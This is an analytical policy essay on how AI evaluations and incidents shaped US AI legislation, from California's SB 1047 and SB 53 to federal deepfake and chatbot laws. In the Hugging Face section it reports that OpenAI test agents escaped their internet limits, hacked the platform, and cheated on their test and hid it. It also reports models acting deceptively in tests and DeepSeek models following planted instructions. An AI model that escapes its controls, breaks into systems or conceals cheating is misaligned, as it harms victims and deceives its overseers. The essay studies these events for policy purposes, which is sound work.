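Much of the technology industry had opposed SB 1047. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among its critics. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom announced with the veto that Li and other experts would help develop the analysis he wanted. Li helped lead the research meant to supply what the bill lacked. However, she had two co-leaders, and the outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent supporter of the bill.

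If Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because evidence was missing, he should have been willing to sign a similar bill once that evidence was available. By the time he signed one in 2025, the evidence was available, but Wiener had also weakened the bill, so it is unclear which change persuaded him.

### What the California report cited

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and even since they released their draft in March 2025. They took no position on any particular bill. These are the main evaluation results they cited in the final version that June:

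| Model | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, February 2025 | "Medium" risk for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomy | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "Substantial probability" that the next model would need stricter safeguards | Anthropic |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks | Google |
| o3 | Outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test | Outside researchers |
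| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the stricter safeguards | Anthropic |

Most of these evaluations are companies' judgments of their own models. A rating of "medium" depends on where the company set its thresholds, and it has no confidence interval. The virology result is closer to a measurement that others could check, but it measures knowledge rather than the chance of an attack.

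Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, early in 2025. It originally contained protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports. A press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener repeated the experts' statement that the companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". A California Assembly committee analysis said the bill sought to implement the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described the report as "an empirical, science-based analysis", which closely matched the wording of his complaint about SB 1047.

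The report therefore influenced the bill, but its evaluation results are much less likely to have done so, because most of the ideas are older than the results.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | California report, 2025 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required | Favours transparency about safety practices | Required |
| Outside checks | Annual audits | Favours outside evaluation | None |
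| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Favours them | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Favours it | Yes |

The March draft, which appeared before the results for o3 and Claude Opus 4, already had sections on transparency, incident reports and thresholds. No duty in SB 53 depends on a test score, but evidence from tests may have prompted one of its clauses. Developers have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 had no such clause, and Bommasani and colleagues had described growing evidence that models behave deceptively in tests. Drafts and emails from Wiener's office might show whether that evidence led to the clause.

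Lawmakers also ignored some of the experts' advice. Bommasani and colleagues thought thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, such as its number of employees, were usually a bad idea, because small companies can build influential and risky models. Yet SB 53's main duties depend on a company's revenue. Lawmakers raised that threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. According to the California Assembly analysis, both changes were made partly to address opponents' concerns. A company with $300 million in revenue therefore escaped the main duties through bargaining, although no evaluation had shown that such companies' models were safe.

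Newsom's complaint in 2024 that the bill covered only the largest models also applies to SB 53, so either he changed his mind about this or it was never decisive. The simplest explanation is that the experts' report made it easier for him to sign a bill that cost the industry less. This use of evidence is partly symbolic, but the report also seems to have led Wiener to add provisions, and symbolic use doesn't usually have that much effect.

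Other states' laws have a similar history. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement that was removed in later negotiations, and blames heavy industry influence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble companies' existing practices have become law. Industry power would explain this, but so would a preference among cautious legislators for practices that several companies have already shown to be feasible.

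### Compulsory testing in Massachusetts

Massachusetts may be the first state to require outsiders to test AI models for catastrophic risks. In July 2026 its Senate attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large developers to publish their own assessment of the risks at least every 180 days. It would also require them to hire independent evaluators to assess each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and would publish a report on whether they disagree with the developer's own estimate of the risk.

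Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the bill wouldn't let the state use evaluators' findings to halt development. If an evaluator found that a model could help someone kill thousands of people, officials would still need another law, or the company's cooperation, to act on that finding. The bill would help findings reach officials, which is the first step from measurement to rule, but leave the later steps to politics.

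Anthropic supports the proposal and OpenAI opposes it. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compares the annual audits in Illinois, which check that companies follow their own safety rules, to a car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also argues that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. This objection would be stronger if the Senate's text made evaluations a condition of release, but the text only sets a schedule for them.

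The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed its version of the bill 148–2 without any AI rules. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers had been working on a compromise since 30 July and were still stuck as of 3 December. The bill dies if they don't finish by 5 January 2027. In November the House majority leader, Michael Moran, said he didn't expect lawmakers to finish all 13 outstanding bills, according to Lisinski (2026) in *Lower your expectations*.

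One of the six negotiators is Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. Moberg (2026) reports in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* that he thinks AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in. Governor Maura Healey left the rules out of her proposal and is trying to attract AI companies. The bill under negotiation also contains a disputed change to a tax rebate law, so a deal on taxes might now do more for independent testing than an alarming test result would.

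### Tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

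Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but it can't have caused the earlier moves to restrict DeepSeek. Texas banned it from state devices in January, New York and Virginia followed in February, and members of Congress proposed a federal ban that month. In March, bureaus in Lutnick's department told staff not to use it on government devices. In July, President Trump's AI plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda, so officials already had specific concerns before they saw the results.

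Officials imposed the early bans mostly because they feared that DeepSeek's app would send users' data to China. CAISI's headline results concern how the models behave, and a model that always refused malicious requests could still come with an app that spied on its users. The 94% figure is also less useful for judging misuse than it looks, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and this applies to downloadable American models too. The hijacking result is probably the most relevant to an agency choosing software, since it concerns harm to the agency itself.

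In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. This time the evaluation came before the order, and it may have won over some undecided members. But legislators had been making similar proposals for ten months. If an evaluation found a Chinese model safer than its American rivals and officials then relaxed a ban, that would be much stronger evidence that the measurement had changed their minds.

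### Biological weapons

Evaluations of biological risk come closer to that test because their results have been mixed. In January 2024 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, reported on an exercise in which small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had an AI model. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

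OpenAI published a similar study that month with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with only about 25 experts in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The next results were more worrying. In the virology test that Bommasani and colleagues cited, o3 answered about 44% of questions correctly, compared with 22% for expert virologists in their own specialities. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people who used Claude Opus 4 to help write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored an average of 63%, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet.

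However, carrying out a plan is harder than writing one. In a trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out that the models gave useful help, and the participants used models from mid-2025. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high score on a written test as a measure of how likely an attack is.

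Policy followed these results only loosely. In July 2024, after the first two studies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended against restricting downloadable models for the time being. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later. That advice fits the early findings well. But in April 2024 the Biden administration had told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. President Biden had ordered work on this in October 2023, before either study appeared, and the work continued despite their reassuring results.

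The more worrying results of 2025 did not produce a quick federal response either. In May, President Trump ordered officials to revise the DNA screening rules within 90 days, mainly as part of a campaign against risky virus research, and they missed the deadline. Companies moved faster. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on releasing it that month, and OpenAI did much the same for a new agent in July. Both companies had decided beforehand what they would do if a model might cross a certain threshold, and both acted as a precaution, without having shown that the model had crossed it. This is modest support for setting thresholds in advance, though a company can add a safeguard to its own product far more easily than a government can pass a law.

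### Research in public comments

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before making it final. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026, examines 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used AI models to extract the sources commenters cited, then counted those sources by type.

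For comments of the same length, universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, government bodies more than five times as often, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade associations cited research about as often as businesses did, but cited legal sources over three times as often. This may be because companies describe their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

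About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers allowed for comment length and differences between organisations. Of the preprints cited, 43.5% have since appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and more of the recent ones presumably will. Because an AI model can be obsolete within a year, officials who waited for peer review would often receive studies of outdated models.

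These figures describe what people submitted to regulators, who may have ignored it. The study cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of their references to public comments, agencies made no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments they reject, which helps them defend the rule in court. Other research has found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules than others do. If this is also true of AI, the commenters who cite the least research could have the most influence.

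Businesses can also lobby, testify to Congress and talk to the press. A company that privately tells officials what a rule would cost can influence the rule without being cited. Even when a rule closely matches what a company asked for, the officials who wrote it may have already agreed with the company.

### How much evidence to require

The same study notes that AI companies often call for evidence-based policy but cite little evidence in their own comments. It suggests these calls may be a way to delay regulation. This is part of a wider dispute about how much evidence officials should have before they regulate AI.

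Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's lead writers, argued with 19 colleagues in *Science* in July 2025 that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding and systematic analysis. They worry that governments will otherwise respond to hype. A rule written for the wrong danger costs money, can be hard to remove, and may leave the public less safe if officials believe they have dealt with the problem.

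Earlier that year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are diffuse or have not happened yet will always have less evidence behind them than harms that are easy to count, such as fraud with a cloned voice. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can decide what to study. Casper and his co-authors compare calls to wait for proof with the tobacco industry's campaign to keep the dangers of smoking in doubt.

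Bommasani's side can reply that it doesn't ask officials to wait until people have died. The *Science* article calls for policies that speed up the production of evidence, including testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and note that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Casper and his co-authors call evidence irreplaceable. They argue that governments should first make rules meant to produce it, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

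The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, and both would probably support SB 53's incident reports. They disagree mainly about what to do in the meantime and whom to trust to use the term "evidence-based".

A simple calculation shows why one standard of proof can't suit every rule. A rule is worth its cost if

chance of the harm × damage the rule would prevent > cost of the rule.

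Suppose an AI-assisted attack would do $10 billion of damage. A reporting rule costs $10 million a year and would prevent a tenth of the damage, or $1 billion. The rule is worth having if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1%. A licensing rule costs $500 million a year and would prevent half the damage, or $5 billion. It is worth having only if the chance is above 10%. An official who thinks the chance is about 3% should support the reporting rule and oppose the licensing rule, and can do so without waiting for a more precise estimate.

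In Illinois, trade groups said that requiring audits of AI companies was premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. They were right that the profession barely existed. But few people will train as AI auditors until somebody has to hire them, so a legislature that waits for the profession to develop may wait a long time. Illinois passed its law anyway, and the first audits are due in 2028.

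### Reasons to discount an evaluation

An official who accepts evaluations in principle can also doubt that a particular one measures what its name suggests. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark score is an inference about a model's ability that depends on assumptions evaluators rarely state. Most evaluators average the results over all questions, which treats every question as equally informative. Another common method gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones, so two models with the same percentage of correct answers can receive different estimates of ability.

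The wording of a question can also change the result. Jo and Wilson write an observed score for question i as roughly

score = ability + effect of the wording + effect of the settings + random error.

Asking many questions reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from using one hand-written wording for each question and the same settings throughout. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly as written, but only 65% when they are rephrased. A 95% interval based on 1,000 questions as written would run from about 77.5% to 82.5%, which looks precise but excludes the 65% that matters in ordinary use. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so tests may underestimate the harm models would do in real use.

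Developers control most of the access that outside testers need. They can choose the version of the model, the time available and what the testers may publish. The Massachusetts bill would limit this control, but the developer would still choose the evaluator and, unless the state found other funding, pay for the work. The bill forbids payment that depends on the results, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. This may be why the bill lets the attorney general rate evaluators on their rigour and track record.

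Officials should discount some company results more than others. A company has a commercial reason to report that its model is safe, so a report that the model might help someone build a weapon is more credible in one respect. But such a report can also serve as advertising, as critics of Anthropic said about Mythos. Outside testing is the best way to tell a credible warning from advertising.

Evaluations also go out of date quickly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models how a benchmark loses value as AI improves. A question separates good models from better ones only if its difficulty is close to what the best models can do, so it loses value once every model can answer it. It also loses value if the answer leaks into the models' training data. In the paper's equations, halving a benchmark's validity doubles the random noise in its scores. Replacing questions gets steadily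 more expensive, because fewer people can write ones hard enough to challenge the best models.

Esposito and Zhang propose that evaluators keep the questions private to slow the leaks, but publish their procedures. Trump's June 2026 order includes a classified benchmark whose procedures are private as well as its questions.

Even a test of the newest model soon describes an old one. At the AI Security Institute's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that AI can handle would grow over the 120 days between evaluations in Massachusetts by a factor of

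2^(3.9 / 4.7) ≈ 1.8.

If AI keeps improving, an accurate evaluation from last year probably understates what this year's models can do. Officials often treat an old study as a reason to wait for a new one, but its age should usually make them more worried about current models.

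## AI incidents and personal tragedies as causes of legislation

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law in response to AI agents that hacked into real companies' systems, although the attacks alarmed members of both parties. By then, cases involving named teenagers had contributed to a federal law on sexual deepfakes and two California laws on chatbots. The vividness of the teenagers' cases can't fully explain the difference, because other bills prompted by the cases of well-known victims failed.

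### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. The company had limited their internet access, but the models got around the limits and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to get help with the test. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack about a week before OpenAI admitted, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

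Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this. Anthropic has disclosed that its own models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

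The attack was sudden, and most officials probably learned of it when the public did, so it resembles a focusing event, although it did no physical harm. It also gave officials information that most earlier evaluations had not. The AI Security Institute had measured how well models could hack when testers asked them to, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. One incident is weak evidence of how often this will happen, but it shows that it can. A legislator who became more worried in July may have been responding sensibly to evidence.

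### The September warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

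Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and not a risk measurement, because he gave no method that others could check. It is also enormous. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1% a year,

and 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. An official who believed Hubinger would have to rank AI above every hazard that governments regulate today. One who didn't believe him had no study to examine.

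Reuters journalist Courtney Rozen reported two days after Coxon's resignation that lawmakers had reacted to it more broadly than to earlier warnings from the companies' staff. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. The incident itself had drawn a quieter response, mostly letters asking OpenAI for information. Congress's summer recess doesn't explain the difference well, since the House was still away when its members reacted to the resignation.

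Coxon's posts therefore seem to have been the immediate trigger, and the incidents probably made them more believable. But some bills came earlier. *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

### Old bills and new arguments

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) then pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure".

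Those doubts were probably not the senators' own, because Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the same bill almost ten months before OpenAI's admission. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) was introduced on 29 September 2025. Hawley was already arguing then that the technology's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported", according to his office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The incident gave the two senators a stronger argument for a position they already held.

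Evaluations may have influenced the bill's contents before the incident gave its sponsors a reason to demand a vote. The 2025 text covers loss of control and "scheming behavior", researchers' term for AI systems deceiving the people who oversee them. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, published tests for scheming in 2024. The bill would also produce more measurements by requiring the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely each model is to cause an incident. Developers that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

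The bill might not have prevented the attack that its sponsors cited. It bars companies from releasing a model unless they join the testing programme, but OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. The department would recommend ways to contain models, but the bill does not require companies to follow the recommendations. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

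On 29 September 2026 Hawley announced another bill that fits the incident better. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Even this bill was partly an old idea, since Hawley had co-sponsored a more general bill on AI companies' liability in 2025, but the clauses on hacking look like a direct response to what OpenAI's agents did.

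Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, is more likely to have changed his mind. In 2025 he pushed for a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI. In September 2026 he said on television that he was writing a bill to regulate AI's "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had said in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while". Cruz may also have wanted much the same thing as before, because a federal law can override state laws, as a rival House bill would for three years.

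### The House leaves for the election

House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November election. He thought warnings of human extinction were overstated, and he worried about losing America's lead over China. He said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). John Barrasso, the Senate Republican whip, did not expect a vote on AI either.

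President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The Pentagon was in court with Anthropic at the time, so Michael had little reason to welcome a warning from the company's staff. Trump was mainly dismissing the forecast of extinction, as his administration had taken AI hacking seriously enough to issue an executive order about it in June.

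Industry opposition alone doesn't explain the delay. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. But the companies disagreed about which rules they wanted. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. A legislator who opposed all of these rules could cite the disagreement as a reason to wait.

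On 29 September Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed a commitment to certain safety values. Trump called it "morally binding". The next day Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI agents. *Rogue AI* (2026), from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, lists the heads of METR and Apollo Research as witnesses, so the incident at least gave two evaluators a chance to address senators. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the recent incidents "warning shots".

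Senators at the hearing mostly argued about the drawbacks of a rule. Joni Ernst, a Republican, acknowledged the fears about AI but said that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" for the same reason. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly stayed close to the president's position, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). More detail about the attack would not have settled what China would do.

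Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents, which would leave policymakers unable to judge the scale of the problem. Measurement could establish that scale, but while Painter could tell senators how many agents took part in one attack, nobody could tell them how many such attacks had occurred.

Democrats won control of Congress in November. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says the outgoing Republican Congress had "declined to pass legislation restricting" aspects of AI. The Democrats' plans for 2027 include independent testing and clearer liability, but Trump could veto both, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, listed the effect of data centres on electricity bills among his priorities.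 States had done more, but their laws on frontier models predate the September warnings.

### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a close attachment to a chatbot. His mother sued its maker, Character.AI, that October. Three months later two California state senators introduced SB 243, which requires companies to direct users of companion chatbots to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts.

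In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had coached him. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that California's chatbot bill gained more public attention after Raine's death and a leak of Meta documents about chatbots' "romantic" conversations with children. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, six months after Raine died and 20 months after Setzer did. Raine's death can't have prompted the bill but may have helped it pass.

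Lawmakers had few statistics. Fortune (2025) mentions the two families' lawsuits, a federal inquiry into several companies, and a watchdog group's tests, in which chatbots gave children dangerous advice about drugs, alcohol and eating disorders. Those tests are closer to capability evaluations than to risk measurements because they don't measure how many children follow the advice.

A large estimate came two weeks after Newsom signed the law. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was

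0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

Even this doesn't measure the harm, since many of those people would have been suicidal anyway and the chatbot may have helped some of them. California's SB 243 will also require companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services, so the state passed the law before it had these numbers.

A second bill, AB 1064, would have denied children access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. Raine's parents supported this bill too, as ArcaMax reports. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, saying that its restrictions might amount to a ban on children using the tools. OpenAI praised the signing of the milder bill, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. Newsom knew Raine's story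 when he considered each bill, so it can't explain why he signed one and vetoed the other. He probably treated them differently because of the breadth of their restrictions and the cost to companies.

Raine's parents kept campaigning. In 2026 California passed another law on companion chatbots and called it Adam's Law. A press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office credits years of advocacy by lawmakers, families and safety experts. The Associated Press's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine holding a photograph of her son at an event on 10 September. A bereaved family may influence legislators more by returning every year than through the emotion of a single hearing, whereas a statistic stays in front of legislators only if somebody keeps presenting it. Hugging Face, which Nvidia was buying for nearly $13 billion, had no bereaved family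 to keep campaigning.

Congress also heard from the families, including Raine's father, who testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a package on children's online safety, but without the legal duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced its own proposals, which cover chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

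In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns against moral panic. Ambrose thinks many of the bills copy measures that already failed on social media, such as age checks and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This is a fair criticism of laws that follow a tragedy, because legislators can learn from one death that something went wrong but not whether a referral to a crisis line would have prevented it.

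### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them. Snapchat removed them about nine months later, after Senator Cruz's office called the company. Cruz and Senator Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fake ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, 19 months after the pictures appeared.

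The statistics available to Congress showed that the problem was common but measured its size poorly. A 2019 count by the company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography, but that percentage doesn't measure the number of victims. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, about 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In a school of 1,000 pupils, those 150 could all have heard of the same picture. Legislators didn't need a precise count, though, because even one case like Berry's may justify a rule that is so easy to follow.

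Cruz could cite a victim from his own state, and the bill's remedy was easy to understand. Companies such as Meta and Snap supported the bill, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Digital rights groups warned that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe, but they persuaded few members of Congress.

The DEFIANCE Act had some of the same advantages but has not become law. It would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue people who knowingly make or share them, with damages of at least $150,000 in most cases unless the victim chooses to claim actual losses. Senators introduced it in January 2024, days after fake images of Taylor Swift spread online, and the Senate passed it that July and again on 13 January 2026. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) reports that the House has not voted on it. Paris Hilton, who says there are more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online, returned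 to Congress on 17 November, ten months after first asking it to act, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* blames House Speaker Mike Johnson alone, since he decides whether the House votes.

### Comparing the explanations

| Case | Event | Law | Time from event to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliston Berry | October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 months |
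| Taylor Swift | January 2024 | None (DEFIANCE Act stalled in the House) | More than 34 months so far |
| Sewell Setzer | February 2024 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | 20 months |
| Adam Raine | April 2025 | Adam's Law, September 2026 | 17 months |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | None | Less than 5 months so far |

Vivid cases clearly helped get AI bills written. Legislators introduced the DEFIANCE Act within days of the Swift images and SB 243 within months of the Setzer lawsuit, when they had only rough statistics. But vividness predicts poorly which bills become law, since Raine's parents supported both a bill that Newsom signed and one he vetoed.

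A simpler remedy and weaker opposition explain those two decisions better, and they also fit the Take It Down Act. Neither explains why the DEFIANCE Act stalled, since its remedy is a lawsuit against individuals and it passed the Senate twice. The main obstacle seems to have been the House leadership. Johnson, with Trump's support, also kept the House from acting on AI agents in September, whereas Trump and his wife had both backed the Take It Down Act. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the president's support from the effect of an easy remedy.

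Harm that has already happened may also matter. Legislators who voted for SB 243 were trying to prevent another death like the ones they had heard about, and they didn't have to accept anyone's forecast about superintelligence to do so. The Hugging Face incident is a mixed case. The attack was real, but it hurt no one physically, and most of the alarm in September was about something far worse that hadn't happened.

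The Hugging Face incident may also still produce a law. The laws in the table took 17 to 20 months, and a federal law on AI agents that took as long would arrive between December 2027 and March 2028. The next Congress may provide a useful comparison if it considers both of Hawley's proposals. His liability bill concerns damage that an AI system has already done, while his testing bill is mostly about harm that might happen later. If past harm persuades legislators more than forecasts do, the liability bill should win more votes. California adopted a principle similar to the liability bill's in October 2025, when Newsom signed a law that stops companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously (California Governor's Office (2025)).
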